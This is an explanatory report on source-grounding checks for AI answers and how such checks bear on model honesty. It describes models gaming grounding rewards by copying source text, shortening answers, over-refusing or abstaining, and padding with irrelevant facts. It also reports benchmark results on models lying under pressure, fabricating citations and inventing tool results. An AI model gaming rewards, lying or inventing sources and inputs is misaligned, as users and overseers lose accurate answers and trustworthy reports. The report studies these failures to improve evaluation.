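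An editor could therefore write that the Leeds clinic had treated 300 more patients than the Bradford one. But if one source gives the Leeds clinic's opening date as March 2019 and another reports that Bradford's patient numbers fell in 2020, the editor could not write that the new clinic had drawn patients away from Bradford. Even placing the two facts side by side could break the rule if the wording implied a connection.

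That conclusion might well be wrong, since the pandemic also began in 2020, but the policy applies whether or not a conclusion is correct. Taken literally, it also excludes many valid deductions, although editors have some latitude with obvious ones.

The reason is that almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, often anonymously, and no expert has to approve the argument. Readers can't tell which editor drew a conclusion or how competent that editor was. If editors could add their own inferences, somebody would have to decide whose reasoning was better in every dispute. Checking whether a published source states the conclusion is much easier, and it leaves the reasoning to authors whom readers can identify and assess.

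Some of this applies to AI assistants, which can produce plausible arguments faster than anyone can check them. Many users also can't judge the reasoning on a specialist subject. A company that uses a model to write reference articles has good reason to adopt Wikipedia's rule unchanged.

The case against drawing new conclusions from sources is much weaker when someone asks an assistant for analysis. The user has requested what Wikipedia forbids, and a reply that only repeated the sources would fail the task. Unlike an encyclopedia article, the assistant can also present a conclusion as its own, show the steps and answer questions about them. But it still matters whose conclusion it is. A link after "The Leeds clinic drew patients away from Bradford" suggests that the conclusion comes from the linked source. If the links are attached to the opening date and the patient numbers instead, the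 reader can see what the sources contributed and what the assistant added.

Suppose a manager asks why Bradford's numbers fell. The assistant gives those two facts with their citations, then writes, "This may mean that the Leeds clinic drew patients away, but the pandemic could also explain the fall." That last sentence would be the most useful one in the reply, but a Wikipedia editor would delete it, and ALCE would give it zero because it has no citation. CiteEval would probably exempt it as reasoning from earlier sentences.

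## What models learn when trained to pass the check

Developers also use grounding checks to score answers in reinforcement learning, where the score serves as the reward. The model writes several answers to the same question, the check scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the check often flags sound inferences, the model may learn to stop making them.

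To illustrate the incentive, suppose a check passes 98% of copied sentences but only 80% of sound inferences, and its errors are independent. The table gives the expected reward for three answers under two common scoring rules.

| Answer | Share of sentences that pass | Chance that every sentence passes |
|---|---|---|
| Five copied sentences and five sound inferences | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Ten copied sentences | 0.98 | 0.82 |
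| Five copied sentences and nothing else | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Nothing in the first answer is wrong, but it gets the lowest reward under both rules. If the reward is the share of sentences that pass, replacing the inferences with sentences copied from the source gives the same reward as deleting them. If one flag fails the whole answer, deleting them gives a higher expected reward, because each extra sentence is another chance to fail.

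Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, write the first rule as a formula. Let ρ be the share of sentences that are copied, and let *s*<sub>c</sub> and *s*<sub>a</sub> be the pass rates of copied sentences and of sentences the model wrote itself. Then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Copying raises the reward whenever copied sentences pass the check more often than the model's own, whatever the reason. The check may be flagging sound sentences, or the model's own sentences may contain more mistakes. A model that copies more after training therefore isn't necessarily reacting to false alarms.

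An output filter that only blocks answers leaves the model unchanged, but one that picks the best of several drafts can favour copying without training. When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of eight answers, the share of copied text rose for all four of their models on every set of questions.

### More faithful, or only more copied?

Summarisation researchers encountered this problem earlier. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) sorted training examples into four groups by coverage, the share of a summary's words that also appear in the source. They trained a copy of BART on each group, without using any method to make it more faithful. On news headlines, people judged 72% of the outputs faithful for the model that copied least (50% coverage) and 89% for the one that copied most (87% coverage). To count as an improvement, a new method should therefore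 produce more faithful summaries than a model that copies equally often.

One method, which drops the training examples a model predicts least accurately, raised faithfulness on headlines from 83% to 87%. But it also raised coverage from 76% to 80%, and interpolating between the four models gives about 88% faithfulness at 80% coverage. Another method, which trained only on words that a checker called DAE labeled factual, beat the comparison on how-to articles but not on headlines.

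Models could also be faithful without copying, though. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgments to choose the most faithful and least copied of the four models' headlines, faithfulness reached 98% with only 64% coverage. The models often produced good summaries in their own words, but a selection step was needed to pick them out.

Two checkers of the time tracked copying more closely than they tracked human ratings. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared checkers' scores with human ratings for 16 summarisation systems. DAE's scores had a correlation of 0.38 with the human ratings but 0.76 with density, roughly the average length of the copied passages. For FactCC, the figures were 0.36 and 0.59. Among systems that were faithful without copying much, both checkers picked the more faithful of two systems only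 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. A checker trained to ignore density was right 59% of the time. Some dialogue metrics had a similar problem with length, and one correlated with the length of a reply about as strongly as with people's ratings.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, got better results using an NLI model as the reward. They trained an 11-billion-parameter summariser on news articles, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. With the weaker of two penalties, the average summary shrank from about 22 words to 18, but the copied passages stayed very short. Human raters judged that 57% of the new summaries were fully supported by the article, up from 27%, and that 78% covered the important points, up from 62%. A model with 220 million parameters did much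 worse, learning to write summaries half as long as the human-written ones.

Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries on which the NLI model's verdict changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the summariser had dropped a detail, such as the suspicion of manslaughter that led to two arrests. In 13, it had become vaguer, writing that two astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". The analysis doesn't separate correct details from invented ones, so it can't show how much sound content was lost.

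The reward also let through some additions to the source. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish Ambassador. Roit and colleagues accept that this is true but count it as an error because the article didn't give his job. The NLI model passed most such additions, so training did little to discourage them.

Detail can even increase when there is no source to copy. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had models write biographies from memory, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and trained the models to prefer the more accurate of two answers. For Llama-2, correct facts per biography rose from 12.2 to 17.1 and incorrect ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0. The writing became plainer, and some biographies no longer told events in a natural order.

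### When the reward is the share of supported sentences

Pham and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of harm. They trained models of up to 9 billion parameters to answer questions from retrieved passages, using a version of MiniCheck to score each sentence. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on one set of questions. "Empty" sentences are those that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The table gives them as a share of the supported sentences that the model wrote itself.

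| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 39% | 74 | 22% | 6% | 46% |
| Reward alone | 99 | 73% | 14 | 18% | 0% | 28% |
| With a penalty for drifting | 92 | 39% | 60 | 29% | 15% | 42% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92 | 12% | 37 | 67% | 65% | 20% |

The model trained with the reward alone scored almost perfectly, but its answers were four fifths shorter and included far fewer of the expected facts. Each penalty reduced one problem and made another worse. When penalised for copying, the model refused most questions.

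False alarms may have contributed, but real errors could explain much of this. The checker flagged self-written sentences 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones. In RAGTruth, people marked errors in 12.2% of self-written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. That ratio is larger, although the labels count some true additions as errors. The checker passed 91% of the self-written sentences whose wording was closest to the source and 75% of those furthest from it. Some of the flagged sentences were probably sound, but nobody labelled them.

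Pham and colleagues' solution is to score sentences individually. A sentence earns credit only if most of it isn't copied, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. Training then compares each sentence with every other sentence written for the same question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the median error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. The models also copied less and refused less often than before training. Refusing less isn't always an improvement, since the models also attempted questions that the passages couldn't answer.

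This removes the reward for copying, but a model still loses credit when the checker wrongly rejects a valid claim. If the checker could do the arithmetic, "Three quarters of its patients came from the city" would earn credit and a sentence copied from the clinic's report would earn none. If it couldn't, the correct calculation would earn zero, the same as an invented staff figure.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), by contrast, train models to copy source text in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*. With 365 training examples, their models beat the best alternative by 12 to 24 percentage points on FaithEval, which tests whether a model follows a text that contradicts what it learned earlier. Some of their example answers only rearrange source sentences, while others add short links that aren't meant to introduce new facts. The researchers append the correct final answer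 where they have one, so the training still allows some conclusions. Training a model this way could suit a medical service that wants the source's own words, but it gives the model little practice in explaining how two passages fit together.

### Paying for detail and relevance

A reward can also include the qualities that a grounding check ignores. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions that call for long factual answers, and checked its claims by searching the web. Their reward has three parts:

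$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

*T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* is the number that the search results support. *B* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. In the results below, a win rate under 50% means a separate judge usually preferred the untrained model's answers.

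| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Accuracy only | 70% | 30.0 | 44% |
| Accuracy and detail | 75% | 38.3 | 37% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68% | 29.0 | 54% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67% | 32.8 | 52% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67% | 44.2 | 46% |

Rewarding accuracy alone didn't make the answers less detailed here. The "+1" in the formula may be one reason, since a perfect answer with one claim scores only 0.5 and a perfect answer with 50 claims scores 0.98. But the model did add true statements that had little to do with the question, and a reward for detail made this worse. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. Adding relevance to the reward corrected the problem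 in the judge model's ratings, but no people rated the answers.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds a general quality score and a length penalty to its factual reward. The penalty discourages long answers, so it can't stop a model from becoming terse.

Changing what counts as an error can help too. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give an answer a reward of 0 if it contradicts the documents they retrieve and 1 otherwise, so a sound conclusion doesn't fail merely because no document states it. After this training, Qwen3-8B's biographies contained an average of 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the net reduction was in false claims. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness stayed at about 54%, whereas rewarding the share of supported claims cut it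 from 55% to 42%.

Models can still game the looser rule. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded the share of claims that weren't contradicted, the model wrote true but less relevant statements. The all-or-nothing version led to very short answers when the penalty for drifting was too weak.

### Learning not to answer

Under the same all-or-nothing reward, "I don't know" always gets the full reward. After training, Qwen3-8B gave that reply to 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Of the questions it attempted, it got 40% right, compared with 22% before training. When the researchers made it answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so it hadn't lost the facts. It had mostly learned to withhold wrong answers, though it also withheld some correct ones.

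Training can also make models abstain too often. *KARL* (2026), a study of rewards for abstaining, found that with a fixed reward for abstaining, abstentions rose quickly and accuracy fell. The paper explains that training often compares several attempts at the same question. If every attempt is either wrong or an abstention, abstaining scores above average whenever it is rewarded more than a wrong answer. The same could happen with a sound inference that a check always flags, because every attempt to state it would score worse than declining to answer.

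*Better Call Reward* (2026) found similar behaviour in models trained on legal questions. The reward measured surface features of the answer and had no penalty for abstaining, and the models became non-committal across the legal tasks tested. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a method for training medical models, rewards a correct answer only if it also meets a faithfulness requirement. This stops a model from earning credit for lucky guesses, but if the check wrongly rejected the inference behind a correct diagnosis, the model would get no credit for accuracy.

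### Whether models lose valid inferences

These studies measure length, copying, supported claims, refusals and readers' or judges' preferences, but none directly measures whether training makes a model draw fewer valid inferences. An answer may become shorter by losing only errors, as most of the biographies seem to have done. But if the model replaces a conclusion drawn from two passages with a fact from one of them, the answer may lose something valuable while its length and number of supported claims stay the same.

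The available measures of reasoning don't show whether training models to pass the check discourages valid inference and synthesis. The model trained by Chen, Asai and colleagues did as well as before on mathematics, but its training included few mathematical problems. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that their trained model often used synthesis and comparison in its reasoning, but they don't report how often it did so before training. The extra supported sentences in Pham and colleagues' results could be conclusions or close paraphrases, since their test for copying only detects matching strings of words.

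The risk may be greatest when a reward applies to each step of a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward that depends partly on whether the evidence entails each sentence of the reasoning, and partly on whether the final answer is correct. The judge would compare a step such as "So 900 came from the city" with the source, even though the step follows from the previous two. If the judge couldn't do the subtraction, the model would earn more reward by restating the patient numbers, unless it needed the step to reach the correct answer. *FARCA* (2026) weights its factual scores by their reliability, which would help if it rated its verdicts on inferences as unreliable.

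A direct test would train two copies of a model with rewards that differ only in whether the check accepts valid inferences. Before and after training, the copies would answer questions that require combining passages, and people would label each sentence of the answers as copied, paraphrased, validly inferred or unsupported. If valid inferences became rarer only under the stricter check, the likely cause would be that the check rejects them. If they became rarer under both checks, the model might be avoiding sentences that it often gets wrong.

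## Which kind of support matters for judging honesty

A flag on "The clinic has 40 staff" doesn't show whether the model lied, guessed or correctly remembered the figure. Judging the model's honesty requires telling these apart.

### Honest, truthful and grounded

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) define an honest system as one that asserts only what it believes, and a truthful system as one that asserts only what is true. A source-grounding check tests neither of these conditions. For a statement *S*, the three are:

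$$\text{honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$
$$\text{truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow S \text{ is true}$$
$$\text{grounded: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{the source supports } S$$

Suppose the source wrongly dates the Leeds clinic's opening to March 2019, and the model has learned elsewhere that it opened in 2018. If the model writes "The clinic opened in March 2019" as its own answer, the statement is grounded but neither honest nor truthful.

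*Representation Engineering* (2023), a study of models' internal activity, divides untruthful outputs into capability failures and dishonesty, and notes that tests of factual correctness usually can't separate the two. Grounding checks usually can't separate them either.

Evans and colleagues didn't want developers to rely on honesty alone. Beliefs are hard to identify in a language model, and a system that gains from saying something false could count as honest by coming to believe it. They proposed a standard against *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. They add that even a statement more than 50% likely to be true can be unacceptable if its wording suggests much more confidence than it deserves.

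Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, think this definition of honesty requires too little, because people can deceive others while believing every word they say. In one of their examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but she went on a date with him the night before. On their account, a statement is honest to the extent that it gives the listener good reason to trust the speaker's cooperation, so a speaker also needs to be informative enough and have adequate evidence.

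Nejati-Mehr and her co-authors' account applies only to things it makes sense to treat as persons, so an alarm clock can't betray the people who rely on it. They take no position on whether an AI system could be a person. Either way, users can check whether an answer misrepresents its grounds by comparing its wording with the evidence. A practical definition of honesty for models therefore requires that a model not assert what it believes is false and not misrepresent its grounds or confidence.

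### Comparing statements with beliefs

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test the first part. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be convenient, such as writing a press statement.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, two related questions test whether the answers fit together. Consistent answers count as the model's belief.
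3. A judge model extracts what each reply asserts, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

If the model's statement differs from its belief, the model has lied. Whether the belief is true affects only a separate accuracy score. The definition of lying also requires an intention to make someone believe the statement, but the benchmark builds this intention into the scenarios and doesn't test for it.

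Among ten leading models of the time, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The automatic verdicts agreed with hand labels 86% of the time. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its earlier replies, its answers matched the verdicts 84% of the time.

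Many later models do much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* ranking, which uses 500 private examples, honesty scores range from about 42% to 96%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scores 95%. But newer models aren't always more honest. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judges the harm to be low, it more often obeys system prompts that ask it to assert something it knows is false.

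The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model gets credit for evading or for having no stable belief. Scale Labs reports that these cases make up about 25% to 35% of responses. If a model gives a different staff figure each time someone asks, it has no stable belief to contradict, so "The clinic has 40 staff" wouldn't count as a lie. MASK's developers explain in their announcement post, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, that they score lies of omission as evasion too, although these can still manipulate what a user believes.

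A grounding check could catch one kind of lie that MASK tests for, if it used the system prompt as its source. In 27% of Scale Labs' private set, the system prompt gives the model the relevant facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. MASK skips the belief questions for these examples because the model already has the facts.

### Where the tests fail

The next table applies both tests to an open conversation about the clinic, where the user hasn't asked for a summary or restricted the model to the source. For the omission, suppose a patient asks whether to go to the clinic, and the source also says that it closed in January 2025.

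| Case | Example | Honest? | Grounding check | Comparison with belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported, but believed and true | "It has 40 staff", recalled correctly from the clinic's website | Yes | Flags it wrongly, if the aim is to judge honesty | Passes it |
| Unsupported and disbelieved | "It has 40 staff", when the model consistently answers 25 to neutral questions | No | Flags it | Catches it |
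| Unsupported, with no belief either way | "It has 40 staff", made up on the spot | No | Flags it | Misses it |
| Supported, but misleading through omission | "It has treated 1,200 patients since it opened" | No, if the model leaves out the closure | Misses it | Misses it |
| Inference presented as quotation | The report states, "Three quarters of our patients live in Leeds" | No | Misses it if it tests only the content | Misses it if it asks only about the share |
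| Invented citation | "It opened in March 2019", with a link to a newspaper article that doesn't exist | No | Misses it unless it follows the link | Misses it unless it asks about the article |

A grounding check gives the same verdict in the first three rows, although only the first claim is honest. But it has an advantage over MASK in the third row, because it can flag an invented claim without establishing what the model believes.

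In the last two rows, the content is sound, but the answer implies the wrong origin for it. A lenient check is no better than a strict one here unless it treats "the report states" and the link as claims to check.

### When missing support becomes dishonest

The table suggests that missing support bears on honesty when a model presents a claim as coming from the source or expresses more certainty than its grounds allow. A model that does neither may be wrong or have ignored an instruction, but the missing support alone doesn't make it dishonest.

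The claim that the clinic treated patients during the pandemic is likely but not certain, and it shows how much depends on wording.

| Wording | What a reader would reasonably conclude | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The report says the clinic treated patients during the pandemic" | The claim appears in the report | Misrepresents the source, so a flag is right |
| "The report's dates suggest that the clinic treated patients during the pandemic" | The report gives a reason to believe this, but it could be wrong | Honest, so a flag would be a false alarm |
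| "The clinic treated patients during the pandemic" | It depends on what the user asked for | Misleading in a summary of the report; somewhat overconfident in a conversation |

When someone asks for a summary, the third wording implies a source even though the claim is unmarked, because readers assume that everything in a summary comes from the original. The same sentence wouldn't imply a source in a conversation about Leeds. A check for honesty therefore needs to take into account the request as well as the source and the answer.

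It also needs to keep the words that mark an inference. If splitting the answer into claims reduces all three wordings to "The clinic treated patients during the pandemic", they will get the same verdict.

Writing "this suggests" before every sentence would not protect a model, because the phrase is itself a claim about the evidence and can be false. "The report suggests that the clinic has 40 staff" misrepresents the report, which gives no reason to prefer 40 to 15. Too much hedging can also mislead, as when "perhaps three quarters of its patients came from the city" makes simple arithmetic sound like a guess. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues count deliberate obscurity against a speaker's honesty.

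The rule misses some kinds of dishonesty because a supported claim can still deceive, as the closed clinic shows. Evans and colleagues suggest a way to find some of these cases. In a method they call *truthfulness amplification*, a user asks the system follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. This works only if the system answers those questions truthfully.

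### Invented sources and invented inputs

A made-up reference is one of the clearest ways to misrepresent a claim's grounds. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups, and models are instructed to cite sources for their factual claims. For questions outside programming, a judge model searches the web to decide whether each cited work exists as described and whether it contains what the tested model attributes to it.

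The table shows the results for research questions. A claim can fail both tests.

| Model | Reference is wrong or doesn't exist | Source doesn't support the content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28% | 74% |
| The same, with web search | 6% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 84% |
| The same, with web search | 7% | 30% |

Both companies have since released stronger models. Still, a check that only confirms that a link works would miss the difference between the columns. Web search removed most of the bad references, but many claims still cited real works that didn't support them. For example, one model's answer cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time.

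That error could be an honest mistake about the paper's contents. A citation to a paper that doesn't exist is harder to excuse, because it implies that the model has a source when it has none. Even then, the model may not be trying to deceive. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in models' first replies reappeared in later ones, and Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes.

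Some of the content failures may also be sound inferences. The judge usually receives only about 1,500 words of the retrieved text, so it could reject a conclusion that draws on distant parts of a paper. Fan and colleagues don't count such cases separately. On a sample of more than 120 claims, their judge agreed with two human annotators on 97% of decisions about references but only 88% of decisions about content.

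Developers now report several of these faults separately, which shows differences that a single hallucination rate would hide. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives separate results for wrong answers from memory, lies under pressure, invented inputs and false claims to have finished a task. When answering factual questions without sources, Mythos 5.1 declines less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. It is also less honest under pressure, but less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task.

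*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives fake tool results as an example of invented inputs. Earlier models often wrote out such results as if they had run a command or searched a database. Mythos Preview instead wrote that it didn't have the tool. It scored 85% and 94% on two tests of invented inputs, compared with previous bests of 62% and 81%, while its MASK score only matched the previous best of 95.4%. Fake tool results would be dishonest even if their numbers happened to be right, because the model never ran the tool.

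A wrong answer from memory doesn't necessarily misrepresent anything, but confidence still matters. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on two other Anthropic models, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first in a test of factual recall but 15th on how often models answer incorrectly when they could decline or admit ignorance. The second measure is closer to honesty, although sincere mistakes also lower the score.

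Separate scores help only if readers know how the company produced them. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't always explain its evaluations properly.

### The case for a strict check

Strict checks have serious advantages, even for someone who cares only about honesty. Other people can audit them. Anyone with the clinic's report can check whether it gives a staff figure, but whether an inference seems reasonable depends on the reader's knowledge and tolerance for risk. Evans and colleagues prefer a narrow rule against falsehoods to a broader rule against misleading people, partly because, they argue, vague standards leave developers unsure what is expected of them and make violations hard to recognise. A company that wants to hide its model's fabrications would also find a vague standard easier to exploit.

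Plausible reasoning can also hide a made-up claim. "With 1,200 patients, the clinic would need about 40 staff" sounds like an estimate, but the model may have made up the staff figure first and the reason afterwards. A strict check rejects the sentence regardless of how plausible it is.

A lenient judge does have to decide, and it may rationalize accepting the claim. In an experiment by Qi and colleagues, GPT-4o was more likely to overlook true additions to a summary when it reasoned step by step. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe a human version of this failure. Suze wants her friend Jeremy to be happy, so when he plays her his music, she unconsciously notices only its strengths and sincerely concludes that it is great. A judge that looks only for ways a source could support a claim is similarly one-sided. If its training is similar to that of the model it checks, it may also be convinced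 by the same bad arguments.

Finally, some users want only what the source says, such as a lawyer who needs to know exactly what a contract contains. Fan and colleagues argue that tests of source-only answering also depend on instruction-following and may not cleanly measure a model's tendency to hallucinate. That objection is fair when a model labels an added fact as outside knowledge. But when a user has asked for source-only answers, an unlabeled addition implies that it came from the source, which misleads the user even if the addition is true.

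### Making the model show its premises

Most of these advantages survive if the check accepts inferences on the condition that the model shows its premises and steps. The staff estimate would then read:

1. The clinic treated 1,200 patients.
2. A clinic of this kind needs one member of staff for every 30 patients.
3. So it probably has about 40 staff.

The source supports the first statement, and 1,200 ÷ 30 is 40. The second statement is invented. It has no source, so a check can flag it by the same strict standard it would apply to a quotation. The pandemic claim would fare better, because it would rest on known dates and a stated assumption that readers could accept or reject.

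This makes the argument auditable, but somebody still has to decide whether a probable step is strong enough. A model can also pick only the premises that support its conclusion, so the check should include a search of the source for evidence against it, such as a note that the building was shut in 2020.

The steps also don't prove how the model reached its answer. It may have written them afterwards, just as it can cite a document it didn't use. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the conclusion follows. But the model would mislead readers if it described the steps as a record of its thinking when they weren't.

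Some readers won't want every premise written out in the answer. A check could require the reasoning steps only for claims it can't confirm directly, and show them when a reader opens the flag on a claim.

### How sure a check should be before it flags

Even with the steps in view, a check will often be uncertain. Whether it should flag a claim then depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that the claim has a fault, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and passing has an expected cost of *pM*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

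$$pM > (1-p)F \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Ferracane and colleagues imagine a medical summary that infers diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar. A false alarm there takes a minute of a doctor's time, while a miss could lead to the wrong treatment. In the other case, a manager wants ideas about why the Bradford clinic lost patients, and the model suggests that the Leeds clinic drew them away. Here a false alarm could remove a useful lead, while a miss wastes a few minutes. These times are invented for illustration.

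| | Medical summary | Brainstorming |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 3 |
| Cost of a miss | 99 | 1 |
| Flag if the probability of a fault exceeds | 1% | 75% |
| Probability that this claim is wrong | 10% | 60% |
| Decision | Flag | Pass |

The check should flag the diagnosis and pass the suggestion, although the suggestion is six times as likely to be wrong.

The rule also shows when a check is too inaccurate to be useful. In the VeriGray test of summaries, 70% of the sentences GPT-5 flagged were unfaithful. The published error rates imply that, excluding disputed sentences, about 6% of those it passed were unfaithful too. If those rates held for the doctor and the manager, the doctor would still need to check the sentences that passed, since 6% is above the doctor's 1% threshold. The manager could ignore the flags, since 70% is below the manager's 75% threshold. GPT-5's verdict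 would change the decision only for users whose threshold lies between 6% and 70%. These rates are averages, though, and a check that gave a reliable probability for each claim would be more useful.

A check can need different thresholds for different faults in the same answer. A weak idea does little harm in a brainstorming session, but a manager might repeat an invented citation to the board. Anyone can also quickly confirm a real citation by looking it up. The check should therefore flag a doubtful citation at a much lower probability of fault than a doubtful idea.

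Similar reasoning applies to the model when it chooses its words. In an example from Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, Norma believes from a weather report that it won't rain. She can honestly say so to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a short walk. But if Bob is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain, she should hedge, because she has reason to think he wouldn't rely on her belief if he knew how strong her evidence was. Her evidence is the same in both cases, and only the stakes differ. A model often doesn't know the stakes, since a question about blood sugar could come from a nurse or a novelist.

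When the stakes are high or unknown, clearer wording may be better than deletion. Instead of "The patient has diabetes", the model could write, "The patient discussed blood sugar, which may point to diabetes, but the conversation doesn't include a diagnosis." The next doctor would be much less likely to treat the inference as established. If this cut the harm of a miss from 99 to 4, the threshold would rise from 1% to 20%, and an inference with a 10% chance of being wrong could stay in the summary.
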